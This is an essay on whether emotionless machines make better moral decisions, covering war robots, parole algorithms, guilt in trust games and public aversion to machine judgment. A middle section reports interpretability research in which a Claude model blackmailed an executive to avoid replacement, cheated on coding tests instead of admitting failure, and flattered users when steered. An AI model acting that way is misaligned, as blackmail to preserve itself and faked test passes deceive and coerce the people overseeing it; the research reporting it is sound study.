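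Kant treats a holy will, which has no contrary desires to overcome, as the standard that people should try to approach, although they will never reach it. He does not think the lack of struggle makes such a will any worse. A parole judge who masters her anger at a prisoner shows virtue, but she would be no less good if she had not been angry. This is a problem for the view that a decision has moral worth only if the agent had to struggle to make it.

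A holy will does right because reason completely determines it. Lacking temptation is not enough, since a stone lacks temptation too. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether a machine could respond to moral reasons, and a robot that obeys a governor could be free of temptation without responding to them.

Kant also thought that people need some of their feelings. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says they should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because sympathy can move them to do what the thought of duty alone might not. An agent with neither a holy will nor sympathy would need something else to make it act well.

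### Soldiers who did not shoot

Arkin quotes Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) on the fear and hysteria of combat. The same book discusses soldiers who had an enemy in their sights but did not want to kill him. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a half-dressed man running along the top of a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow creature", and he did not fire. Robert Graves, in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German.

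Walzer points out that the laws of war allowed soldiers to kill both the man in the bath, whom Graves would not shoot, and the man with falling trousers, whom Orwell spared. A robot that perfectly obeyed those laws could therefore have killed them too. Engineers could add a rule against shooting soldiers who pose no immediate threat, and it would have protected the man in the bath better than Graves's scruples did. But somebody has to think of the rule in advance and the army has to want it, whereas Orwell spared the man without being asked to.

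Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), argues that compassion also protects civilians. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can identify with her fear and see that nobody means any harm. An autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two people with guns.

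The example involves two abilities, understanding what is going on and caring about the people involved. A better machine might understand the scene without feeling anything, and a rule could then stop it from shooting. Human Rights Watch also argues that a dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but would not have to worry about machines that simply obey. Better engineering does not answer this argument so easily. Arkin's governor would block an unlawful attack, but the dictator's engineers could remove it more easily than they could remove the soldiers' pity.

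Another objection is that killing by machine is disrespectful, however well the machine behaves. *Robots and Respect*, which follows two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics, finds the basis for this objection weaker than some critics suppose but still strong enough to support a ban.

### How often feeling prevents harm

There seems to be no reliable count of how often emotion prevents wrongs in war and how often it causes them. Wrongs leave bodies and sometimes court records, but when a soldier decides not to shoot, usually nobody knows unless he writes about it. Orwell thought that incidents like the one with the trousers happened all the time in all wars, but this was only his impression.

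The closest thing to a count is Arkin's report of a claim by the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall. In one set of interviews with 400 men who had fought in the Second World War, Marshall claimed, only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the opportunity. Arkin presents this as a failing of human soldiers, but if they held their fire because they did not want to kill, it is also evidence of widespread restraint.

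The figures are doubtful. The historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had probably not collected such statistics systematically. Even if the figures were right, some of the men may have held back out of fear of drawing fire, not out of compassion. They were also sparing enemy soldiers, which does not show how they would have treated civilians.

Individual cases can show that feelings lead people both to do harm and to prevent it, though not how often each happens. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers. Their company had recently lost men to mines and booby traps, and some of the soldiers wanted revenge. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the villagers out.

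Robots that worked as Arkin hopes would not have taken revenge, and nobody would have needed rescuing. But if one robot had wrongly classified everyone in the village as a fighter, others running the same program would probably have made the same mistake, and none of them would have been appalled. Soldiers' feelings are unreliable, but they differ from one soldier to another, so one soldier may object to what the others are doing. An army could get some of this protection by having a separate system, or a person, check the robots' targets.

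### Doing what would be wrong for a person

Arkin wants machines to follow the rules for human soldiers more closely than soldiers do. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2017) argue that some of those rules may not apply to machines. Most people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save two others. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, tend to disagree. According to *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book that contains their chapter, Talbot and his colleagues think robot ethics should be consequentialist because robots are not really moral agents. Semler adds that they think robots lack the mental capacities for moral agency because robots lack phenomenal consciousness.

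The idea is easier to accept for things that are obviously not agents. If a falling rock kills one hiker but blocks a landslide that would have killed two others, the rock has done nothing wrong, and one person dies instead of two. Suppose that keeping a harmless but notorious prisoner locked up would deter two murders. A parole judge who kept him in prison for that reason would wrong him by using him as a deterrent. If a machine is no more an agent than the rock, it would not wrong him by recommending that he stay in prison for the same reason.

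But the machine, unlike the rock, is there because a parole board chose to install it. The Philosophers' Magazine reports that Talbot and his colleagues do not infer that human beings, who are moral agents, are permitted to create such robots. If the board knows that its machine will sacrifice prisoners in this way, the board seems to be using them too. The argument may show that the machine does no wrong, but a prisoner kept in his cell can still complain about the board.

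Talbot and his colleagues have another argument that might excuse the people who program the machine. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, explain it with an example about headaches. It may be wrong to kill one person to cure any number of headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion of them. On this view, as harm becomes less likely, the moral constraint against risking it may weaken faster than the reason to provide a benefit. A programmer could then program a machine to ignore the constraint in a situation that will almost certainly never arise.

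Francis and Karhu doubt that reasons against harming people differ from reasons to benefit them in this way. They also point out that a car company programs many cars. If each of 100,000 cars has a 0.01% chance of getting into a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of them will is about 0.0045%. A parole machine that handles many thousands of cases would raise the same problem.

They nevertheless think that people may sometimes program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a person to do. In their main example, a disease will kill two of three unconscious patients, but nobody knows yet which two. A drug would kill the patient who would have survived and save the other two. Once a doctor knows which patient is safe, giving the drug means knowingly killing that patient to save two. But programming a robot in advance to give the drug reduces each patient's chance of death from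 two-thirds to one-third, so it is in the interest of all three.

This argument depends only on what people know when they program the robot, not on whether it has feelings. Its lack of feeling could still be useful, because a nurse with the same instructions might look at the healthy patient and be unable to carry them out. The example is hard to apply to parole. The three patients have equal chances beforehand, whereas a parole board already knows a great deal about its prisoners, and many of those who would lose from a policy could predict that they would.

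The difference between machines and people can also count against machines. Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* (2021), argues that human beings have reasons to help one another that unfeeling robots lack, because people expect good will from each other. If a woman falls on the stairs and tells a stranger she can get up by herself, he may still be justified in helping her. A robot would have less reason to go against her wishes. On this view, an action permissible for a judge might not be permissible for a machine in the judge's place.

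### Machines that learned from human writing

These arguments are about machines with nothing like emotions, but language models may have something like them. They first learn to predict text that people have written, and representing whether a character in a story is calm or desperate makes it easier to predict what he will do next. Developers then train the model to play a particular character, the assistant that users talk to, and what the model has learned about human emotions can affect how that character behaves.

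In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer versions have since replaced. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write many short stories about characters with that emotion, recorded the activity inside the model as it processed the stories, and averaged the results. They then subtracted what the emotions had in common to get a pattern of activity for each one.

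The patterns responded to more than emotional words. Their activity changed when the researchers gave the model a message about taking a painkiller and changed only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The researchers then used a technique called steering, strengthening or weakening individual patterns while the model was working, to see whether its behavior would change.

In one test, the model acted as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the early version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Slightly strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised this rate to 72%, and weakening it by the same amount reduced the rate to zero.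 Strengthening the "calm" pattern also reduced the rate to zero, and weakening that pattern raised it to 66%.

Steering had similar effects on cheating. The researchers gave the model seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, and counted how often it found a trick to pass the tests instead of admitting that it had failed. Cheating rose from about 5% at the weakest setting of the "desperate" pattern to about 70% at the strongest.

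So far this fits Arkin's view that strong emotions lead to bad conduct, except that here nobody need feel the emotions. Other results fit his critics' view. Weakening the "nervous" pattern made blackmail more common, and the model expressed few moral reservations. In one run it coolly argued that blackmail was ethically justified. Strengthening pleasant patterns such as "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to give in to users or flatter them, while weakening these patterns made it harsh. With the "loving" pattern strengthened, it encouraged a user who believed that his paintings predicted disasters.

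Removing everything that resembles an emotion would therefore be a poor way to make such a model behave well. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming instead for a balance, like that of a trusted adviser who can disagree warmly. They tested one model in situations designed to tempt it, and they changed its internal activity directly. Their results show that these emotion-like patterns can affect conduct, but not how often they cause trouble in ordinary use.

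### Functional and felt emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts cause it to behave somewhat as a person would under the influence of an emotion. They stress that their results do not show that the model feels anything.

Some of their findings suggest that these states are unlike human emotions. The same pattern for fear can be active whether the user, a character in a story or the assistant is frightened. The researchers also found no lasting mood. The patterns in the model mostly followed whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

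Critics object even to the word "functional". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that an emotion in an animal reorganizes its attention, motivation and speed of decision, while the representations in Claude only alter its output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear without being afraid, and that steering could work simply because the model uses emotion concepts to predict text. Better evidence that a system had its own emotion would be a state that depended on the system's history and circumstances in ways that human writing could not fully explain.

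These objections do not refute the blackmail results. A novelist does not have to feel desperate to write a desperate character who commits blackmail. The same may be true of a language model, but its character may have access to a real email account. Arkin's argument holds only if machines are free of the effects of fear and anger, and a machine could have those effects without the feelings.

The kind of parole machine therefore matters. The statistical model that Laqueur and Copus built has no representation of desperation that could affect its estimates, but a chatbot that reads a prisoner's furious letters and his mother's plea might have one. Its mistakes could also be harder to notice than those of an angry judge, whose face or voice may show her anger. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" pattern in the programming tests, the model cheated more often, but its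 writing could still sound calm. They propose monitoring the patterns directly while a model is in use, and warn that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide what is going on inside.

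## Guilt and hesitation as grounds for trust

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the American economist Robert Frank argued that moral emotions such as guilt and anger lead people to keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. These emotions can show in a person's face or voice, which he argued helps others judge whom to trust. If he is right, a machine without feelings lacks both this restraint on its conduct and the usual way of showing people that it can be trusted.

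### Frank's theory

Frank built on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people can gain by giving up options. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) gives the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his army. The enemy then knows that the general cannot retreat, and may retreat instead. Guilt could work similarly. A woman who would feel terrible about cheating her business partner has lost the option of cheating him comfortably, and if he knows this, he will be more willing to do business with her. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) makes the same point about blushing, which may expose a lie, but there can be "great advantage in being known to be a blusher" where people need trust.

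She could also stay honest by calculating that her reputation is worth more than anything she could steal. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* that guilt matters most for people who overvalue immediate rewards, because it counteracts the temptation. Collins objects that Frank underrates calculation, since people cheat less when others are likely to find out.

Economists study such situations with the trust game, based on a 1995 experiment by Joyce Berg and colleagues. Suppose an investor has $10 and can send it to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter triples the money, so the trustee receives $30 and can either keep it all or return $15. A trustee who cares only about money keeps the $30. An investor who expects this sends nothing, so he ends up with $10 and the trustee with nothing, although they could have had $15 each.

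Now suppose that keeping all the money would make the trustee feel guilty, and that this guilt would be as bad for her as losing an amount *G*. Keeping everything is then worth 30 − *G* to her, and returning half leaves her with 15, so she returns half only if *G* is greater than 15. If *G* were 10, she would feel uncomfortable but still keep everything.

The investor can't see *G*. If *p* is the probability that the trustee will return 15, sending the money gives him 15*p* on average, and keeping it gives him 10. He should send it only if *p* is more than two-thirds, so he may do better to keep the money even when the trustee is more likely than not to return 15.

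Experiments give the theory some support. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, found evidence consistent with people living up to others' expectations to avoid guilt. *Predictable and predictive emotions* describes trust games in which trustees who broke a promise reported more guilt and shame afterwards than those who kept one. These promise breakers could feel guilt, but it was too weak to stop them, or they did not foresee it. Being able to feel guilt is therefore not enough to make someone trustworthy.

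*Emotions as strategic signals* criticizes the game theory behind Frank's account, arguing that Frank has to rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's view that a rational person can be disposed to cooperate with others who share the disposition, even when cheating them would bring a greater benefit. Critics have severely attacked that view. However, the trustee example does not depend on it. If the trustee's guilt is strong enough, keeping the money is worse for her than returning it, so returning it is rational without any special theory of rationality. Frank's account then depends on two factual claims, that people's guilt is often strong enough and that others can detect it.

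### What could replace guilt in a machine

A machine in the trustee's place might have no use for money, so even a slight tendency to return it would be enough. But the machine's owner may want the 30. A company that sold a parole machine and also ran private prisons would profit from every prisoner the machine kept in prison, whether or not the machine wanted anything.

A penalty could give the owner a reason to be honest. If inspectors detect only one in ten cases of cheating, the fine has to be more than 150 to outweigh a gain of 15 from each. Guilt has the advantage that it doesn't depend on inspectors, since a person can feel guilty about something nobody else will discover.

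Engineers could instead make the software always return 15. In this simple game, that fixed rule would work better than guilt, which varies from person to person. But the rule works because everybody knows in advance what cheating would be. Suppose the trustee is allowed to pay in vouchers, and she knows that the shop that accepts them will close tomorrow. She could feel guilty about sending them even though no rule forbids it, while software that only checked the amount would send them.

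Training might produce a more flexible tendency to deal fairly. Some evidence shows that it changes how language models behave in trust games, though only in the investor's role of deciding how much money to send. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models trained on favourable or unfavourable descriptions of AI users with the original models. OLMo originally sent an unfamiliar person an average of $2.30 out of $10. It sent $3.40 after the favourable training and $1.10 after the unfavourable training. Qwen sent more than before after either kind of training, even though the unfavourable kind lowered its trust scores on a questionnaire. Because training can change a model's behaviour in a different direction from its answers, anyone who relied on training in place of guilt would have to check what the model did with the money.

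### Punishing something that cannot suffer

A trustee who feels no guilt might still return the money because she fears prison. Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that machines cannot be pressured this way, because something that cannot suffer cannot properly be punished. The Gradient discusses his example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

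Sparrow thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets. He thought it would also be unfair to blame the commander, because the aircraft chose its own targets. Destroying the aircraft might frustrate its aims, but he held that this would punish it only if its suffering mattered to us morally, so that we would feel we had done something terrible if it turned out to be innocent. Sending an aircraft that could suffer like that would defeat the purpose of using machines in war, since the army would again be risking beings whose suffering matters. Sparrow concluded that using weapons that choose their own targets is unjust to the enemy, who are owed at least that someone accept responsibility for their deaths. He later held that designers and users are responsible even for what they did not foresee, which would leave someone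 to punish.

Stephen Kershnar replies that a woman about to die of natural causes may still use force to defend other people, even though nobody could later hold her to account for a mistake. He adds that the law could make whoever deploys the robot liable. The Gradient objects that the person held liable may not deserve blame.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare military robots to bridges. If engineers properly build a bridge to survive the worst storm in 500 years and a worse one destroys it, nobody is to blame. On their view, an army may use robots that endanger civilians less than human troops would, as long as the risk is as low as technology allows. The Gradient replies that a well-trained battalion could meet the same standard, and people would still blame one of its soldiers for choosing to commit a war crime. This reply is good if the robot chooses as the soldier does. If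 it does not, the bridge comparison seems reasonable, and it also fits a parole machine that only estimates risk.

The Gradient proposes that a robot that responds to blame would have "machine guilt", an internal record of how serious its wrong was. People could disable such a robot to express condemnation, and other robots could learn from what happened to it. The robot would feel no pain, but The Gradient argues that pain matters in human punishment partly because it helps wrongdoers reform, and that a wish to see wrongdoers suffer for its own sake is not worth satisfying. The essay ends by asking why anyone would punish such a robot if telling it that it had done wrong would have the same effect.

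Some people would still want to see someone suffer. John Danaher, whose argument The Gradient discusses, worries that if nobody thinks the robot deserves punishment, people might look for a scapegoat, such as a programmer. But people do sometimes hold robots accountable. In an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), a robot called Robovie wrongly told participants they had lost a game. Many argued with it, and 65% later said it was at least somewhat accountable.

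People can fear a punishment they have never experienced, and for someone deciding whether to trust a machine, this is the more important difference. A judge who has never taken a bribe knows what would happen if she did. Machine guilt, as The Gradient describes it, begins with criticism of something the robot has already done, so it can't protect the first victim. Engineers can reduce this problem by letting a machine make its early mistakes in simulations, where it can decide thousands of invented cases before a real one. Nobody can train a judge that way, but the simulations help only if they resemble the real cases.

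### Guilt in simulated agents

Researchers have also simulated guilt in agents that have no feelings. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025), populations of agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent either defects or cooperates, and cooperating lowers its own score a little and raises its partner's by more. Guilt is a number that the program subtracts from an agent's score after it defects. Some guilty agents then start to cooperate, while others continue to defect despite the loss. Agents tend to copy the strategies of higher-scoring agents, so those strategies spread.

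Guilt helped cooperation spread only if it lowered an agent's payoff at least as much as cooperating did. If it lowered the payoff less, agents that accepted the loss and kept defecting did better than agents that reformed. The trustee whose guilt is worth only 10 shows the same problem.

Strong guilt was not enough either, because defectors without guilt easily exploited agents that reformed regardless of how their partners behaved. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarizes an earlier version of the model, in which cooperation thrived only when agents limited their guilt to partners that also acted on guilt. In the model by Cimpeanu and colleagues, checking whether a partner does so has a cost. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, cooperating costs 1 and benefits the partner by 2, and guilt costs slightly more than 1. By their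 formula, agents that check their partners have the advantage over guiltless defectors as long as checking costs less than about 0.7.

These results apply to populations in which any agent can meet any other. When agents dealt only with their neighbours in a network, guilty agents could form clusters that protected them from defectors, and even some guilty agents that never checked their partners survived. Guilty agents did especially well in networks where a few agents had many connections and cooperation was very beneficial.

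The simulations show that something with the effects of guilt can support cooperation even when the agents feel nothing. But the researchers wrote the rule that makes some guilty agents reform, and an agent that gives up some of its payoff to check its partner's guilt is never wrong about it, whereas people have to judge whether someone feels guilty or is only pretending. Copying this kind of guilt in a parole machine would also be a bad idea, because a judge owes a fair hearing even to a prisoner who feels no remorse.

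### Whether guilt shows

Frank's theory requires guilt to be hard to fake. Collins doubts that it is, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Frank allows for some cheats. If everyone were honest, nobody would bother to look for signs of dishonesty and cheats would prosper, but if cheats were common, honest people would take care to find one another. A population could therefore settle into a mixture of honest people and cheats.

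*Guilt, Games, and Evolution* (O'Connor, 2016) argues that guilt is easier to fake than joy or fear because it has no standard facial expression. For *Are there non-verbal signals of guilt?*, Julle-Danière, Whitehouse and colleagues (2020) filmed 131 people to look for signs of guilt. They asked members of one group to save their work on a memory stick, then told them the stick was corrupt and everyone's data had been lost, and implied it was their fault. The researchers had planned to record blushing, but nobody blushed. Frowning and touching the neck were the movements most closely linked to guilt, but how guilty people felt differed from how guilty they looked to others.

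People may also fail to use an informative sign. In an experiment that Reed and DeScioli describe, pairs of people talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma for money. Those who smiled more were more likely to cooperate, even when their smiles did not look genuine. But seeing more smiles did not reliably make their partners cooperate. The partners may have doubted the smiles, or they may have believed them and seen a chance to take advantage.

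O'Connor thinks a costly apology can make up for a face that doesn't reliably show guilt. In her example, Bob works in a cupcake factory for one cupcake a day and steals an extra one. He offers to clean the whole factory to show he is sorry. The cleaning wouldn't be worth it if he meant to steal another cupcake tomorrow, but it is worth it to keep his job for years. In the illustrative trust game, a trustee who has kept the money might pay 35 to be trusted again. If she plans to keep the next 30 as well, she loses 5. If she plans to return half each time, she keeps 15 per game and has more than recovered the 35 after three games.

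A chatbot loses nothing by apologizing. *From Apology to Action* (2026) describes a test of such apologies in which language models can apologize during a prisoner's dilemma and researchers record whether they then cooperate. A model might give "repair trust" as its reason for apologizing and then defect in the next round. The company behind a chatbot could make apologies costly by paying compensation whenever the chatbot wronged someone, but this would be evidence about the company's intentions and reveal little about the chatbot's.

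### What people infer from a hard choice

Hesitation before a grave choice might be another sign of conscience. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) studied how people judge someone who would kill one person to save several. Participants read about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path, then learned what another participant had said about pushing him. In a version with real money, 144 people played a trust game as investors. They sent 59% of their money to a partner who had said that killing is just wrong, and 40% to one who had said it was better to save five lives.

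In the next experiment, 292 people also learned whether their partner had found the question very easy or very difficult. When a partner who would push the man had found the choice difficult, participants judged that partner less immoral and were less reluctant to be paired with them. The difficulty suggested that the partner also felt the force of the rule against killing. Difficulty had a weaker effect on ratings of trustworthiness and no detectable effect on how much money people sent. Everett and colleagues could not tell whether the game was too imprecise to detect a difference or whether people say one thing about hesitation and do another.

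In some cases, people in these experiments trusted partners who would sacrifice a life as much as, or more than, partners who would not. When turning the trolley onto another track would kill one worker instead of five, investors sent about as much to partners who would turn it as to partners who would not. In another story, a soldier caught in a trap begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Investors sent 64% of their money to partners who would kill him to spare him this, and 51% to those who said that killing is always wrong. A machine that followed an absolute rule against killing might therefore seem less trustworthy than one that would kill the soldier to spare him torture.

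FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2017 study by Bostyn and Roets as confirming the main result, that people place more trust in those who reject the sacrifice. Bostyn and Roets also tested whether that trust was deserved. People who rejected the sacrifice contributed more in a game about a common fund, but they returned no more money than others in trust games, so at least in that setting, investors were relying on a poor guide to who would repay them.

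*Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) qualifies the finding further. The researchers varied five features of the dilemmas, such as whether the harm came from acting or from failing to act. These features made some difference, but participants' own moral views mattered much more. Participants favoured people who shared their view on whether such sacrifices were acceptable. Everett and colleagues had found a less even pattern in the footbridge case, where participants who would push the man generally trusted both kinds of partner equally. When people seem to be detecting good character, they may partly be favouring those who agree with them.

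### When hesitation counts against someone

Most people would think well of a judge who took three days to decide whether to release a man who might kill, but not of one who took three days to decide whether to accept a bribe, even if she refused it.

Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro tested this idea in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2012) by asking 119 people about two men who each find a wallet full of cash. Justin decides quickly what to do, and Nate decides after long deliberation. Participants thought Justin had a better character than Nate when both men handed in the wallet, and a worse one when both kept the money.

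In a second experiment, 553 students judged a poor mother whose wealthy employer offered to triple her salary if she let him adopt her son. His interest in the boy seemed sinister. Participants condemned her more if she accepted in three seconds than if she took three days. They thought slightly better of her if she refused in three seconds, though this difference could have been due to chance. Critcher and colleagues explain that a quick decision seems certain, which suggests that the person had no strong motive to do the opposite, while a long delay suggests that good and bad motives were more evenly matched.

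Jordan and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, used economic games to study people who help without first checking what it will cost them. People were less likely to check when others could see how they decided. In a trust game, others trusted those who had helped without checking more, and these helpers did return more money, so their lack of hesitation was a reliable sign of trustworthiness. Someone who helps without checking the cost is less likely to back out when it is high.

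Hesitation is a good sign only when it comes from a motive we want the person to have. A judge's hesitation over freeing a dangerous prisoner suggests that she cares about both his freedom and the public's safety, but hesitation over taking a bribe suggests that she wants the money.

A machine's speed is even weaker evidence of its motives, because it depends mostly on the hardware and the amount of computation. People also seem to interpret a machine's speed differently from a person's. In seven studies published in 2020, Emir Efendić and colleagues found that people thought slow predictions from a human were more accurate than quick ones, but thought slow predictions from an algorithm were less accurate. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but expected prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so its effort did not reassure them. These were judgments about accuracy, not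 moral character, but they suggest that a company might lose people's confidence if it made its parole machine pause before each recommendation to seem thoughtful.

### Why scripted anguish tells us nothing

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows how much a sign of anguish should change an observer's trust in a person. The observer multiplies the odds that the person is trustworthy by how often trustworthy people show the sign, divided by how often untrustworthy people do.

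Suppose, for illustration, that half of all trustees are trustworthy, and that 80% of the trustworthy ones and 30% of the untrustworthy ones show difficulty over a grave choice. Out of 200 trustees, 80 trustworthy ones and 30 untrustworthy ones will show difficulty, so a trustee who shows it has about a 73% probability of being trustworthy. An investor who needs a probability above two-thirds should send his money to this trustee, although he should have kept it when the probability was 50%. If a trustee shows no difficulty, the probability falls to about 22%.

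Now suppose a company programs all its machines to sigh and say how painful the decision is. If half of the 200 machines are trustworthy, 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy machines will behave this way. The probability that any one of them is trustworthy stays at 50%, so the investor should keep his money. Real anguish would be just as uninformative if every machine felt it, whether or not it went on to act well.

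Human signs of guilt and hesitation can lose their value in the same way. In the illustrative example, the investor should send his money on this evidence only if trustworthy people are more than twice as likely as untrustworthy people to look troubled. Once 40% of untrustworthy people have learned to look troubled, the evidence is no longer strong enough. Parole boards face this problem when prisoners learn what remorse is expected to look like.

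A display of guilt or hesitation could be informative if it varied with the facts. If a parole machine flagged a case as difficult only when its estimate was close to the cut-off for release, the board would know which cases to examine more carefully. But the flags wouldn't show whether the machine was trustworthy, since a badly designed machine could have close cases too. Monitoring the emotion-like patterns inside a model, as Sofroniew and colleagues propose, might provide better evidence, but researchers would first have to show that models with a certain pattern behave better than models without it.

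### Emotional robots and deception

A machine's anguish seems deceptive if it wins people's trust but gives them no information. The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow made a similar complaint in 2006 about robots that look after elderly people. They argued that people who feel loved by such robots usually do so because they wrongly believe the robots have feelings.

Coeckelbergh, in *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, divides this complaint into three accusations: that the robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He rejects the first because present robots have no intentions, and their designers usually want to make them easy to communicate with, not to mislead anyone. He adds that some deception is harmless, since nobody objects to showing children films in which rabbits talk and have feelings.

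Coeckelbergh also asks what "real" emotions means. If real emotions must come from a living body, then a robot's are not real, but he doubts that this matters to someone who enjoys talking to the robot. If they must express a true inner self, he doubts that even humans have one. He suggests that people may one day ask whether a robot's emotions are appropriate to the situation instead of whether they are authentic.

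Judging a display of emotion by whether it suits the occasion seems right for films and toys, because a child who watches a rabbit cry is not deciding whether to trust it. At a parole hearing, however, a victim's family might take a machine's show of anguish as evidence that it had weighed their loss. The display could suit the occasion and still lead them to believe this without justification.

Coeckelbergh advises designers who want people to trust their robots to avoid, for now, designs that provoke accusations of deception. A parole machine that followed his advice would tell the family how close the decision was and which facts had counted most, but would not say that the decision had been painful.

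## Why people object to machines making moral decisions

The family might believe all of this and still object that a machine made the decision. Many people share that objection. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies in which people in the United States and Canada considered machines that drive cars, grant parole, order surgery or fire missiles. Participants nearly always preferred that a human decide.

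### Cars, parole, surgery and drones

In the simplest study, 242 people read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions. Half read that a human driver would make these decisions in a new car model, and half that a computer program would. They then rated from 1 to 5 whether it was appropriate for the driver or program to decide, whether the driver or program should be the one to decide, and whether someone should forbid the driver or program from deciding. Bigman and Gray averaged the answers into a permissibility score, which was 4.33 for the human driver and 2.80 for the program, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

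In another study, on parole, half of the 241 participants saw a picture of a supercomputer called CompNet, and the others saw a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and members of the community. Everyone read that parole decisions depend on the prisoner's criminal history, rehabilitation and likelihood of reoffending, but also on his remorse and on emotional testimony from victims. Participants rated it more permissible for the committee to make these decisions (3.42) than for CompNet (1.80). The references to remorse and emotion may have made a computer seem especially unsuitable.

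People might object to machines because they expect worse decisions from them, so Bigman and Gray also told participants how some decisions had turned out. In one story, a boy hit by a car will probably never walk again. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate. In another story, an officer or a computer orders a drone strike on a terrorist in a crowded suburb.

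| Decision | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death decisions while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Surgery, and the child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Surgery, and the child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| Drone strike that misses the terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| Drone strikes in a later study, good and bad outcomes combined | 1.90 | 3.53 |

In the later drone study, participants viewed both the officer and the computer more favorably when the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. But the gap in how they viewed the two did not reliably shrink.

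This does not show that people ignore results. A passenger who gets home safely can still object that the driver was drunk, because one good outcome is weak evidence that the driver should have been driving. An experiment can test whether people care about results only if it shows them a track record, as Bigman and Gray did in a different study.

### Perceived agency and perceived experience

Psychologists have found that people judge other minds by how much agency and experience they seem to have. Agency is the ability to think, plan and control oneself, and experience is the ability to feel. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in the parole study rated the committee 3.88 for agency and CompNet 2.73. The difference in experience was much larger, with the committee rated 3.70 and CompNet 1.20.

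Chatbots have not changed this pattern much. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated Jennie, a robot dog, the most capable of feeling among the AI systems, but still far below an ant. The AI system they rated best at planning, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, scored about the same as a chicken. Yet they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for causing harm as a chimpanzee, so people can hold a machine somewhat responsible while thinking it feels almost nothing.

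Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to estimate how far these perceptions account for the objection to machines. They measured the gap in permissibility between machine and human, then estimated how permissibility varied with perceived agency and perceived experience among participants who read about the same decider. They used these estimates to calculate how much of the gap was associated with each perception. In the parole study, about half of the gap was associated with CompNet's lower perceived agency and about a tenth with its lower perceived experience. Neither accounted for the remaining 40%.

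Perceived experience seemed to matter more in the first drone study, where it accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. But participants had read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the officer had plenty. When Bigman and Gray repeated the study without these descriptions, the share fell to about half. In the story where Jason recovers, which also had no such descriptions, perceived agency accounted for part of the gap, but perceived experience had no detectable effect.

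Even the larger estimates do not prove that people object to machines because machines seem unfeeling. Participants were randomly assigned to read about a machine or a person, so that difference must have caused the gap in permissibility. But how much feeling each participant saw in the machine was not randomized. Someone who already hated the idea of a computer granting parole might have called it cold and stupid for that reason.

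The later drone study suggests that this can happen. Participants attributed more mind to the decider when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), although they had read the same description of the decider. If approval can make people see more mind in something, disapproval can presumably have the opposite effect.

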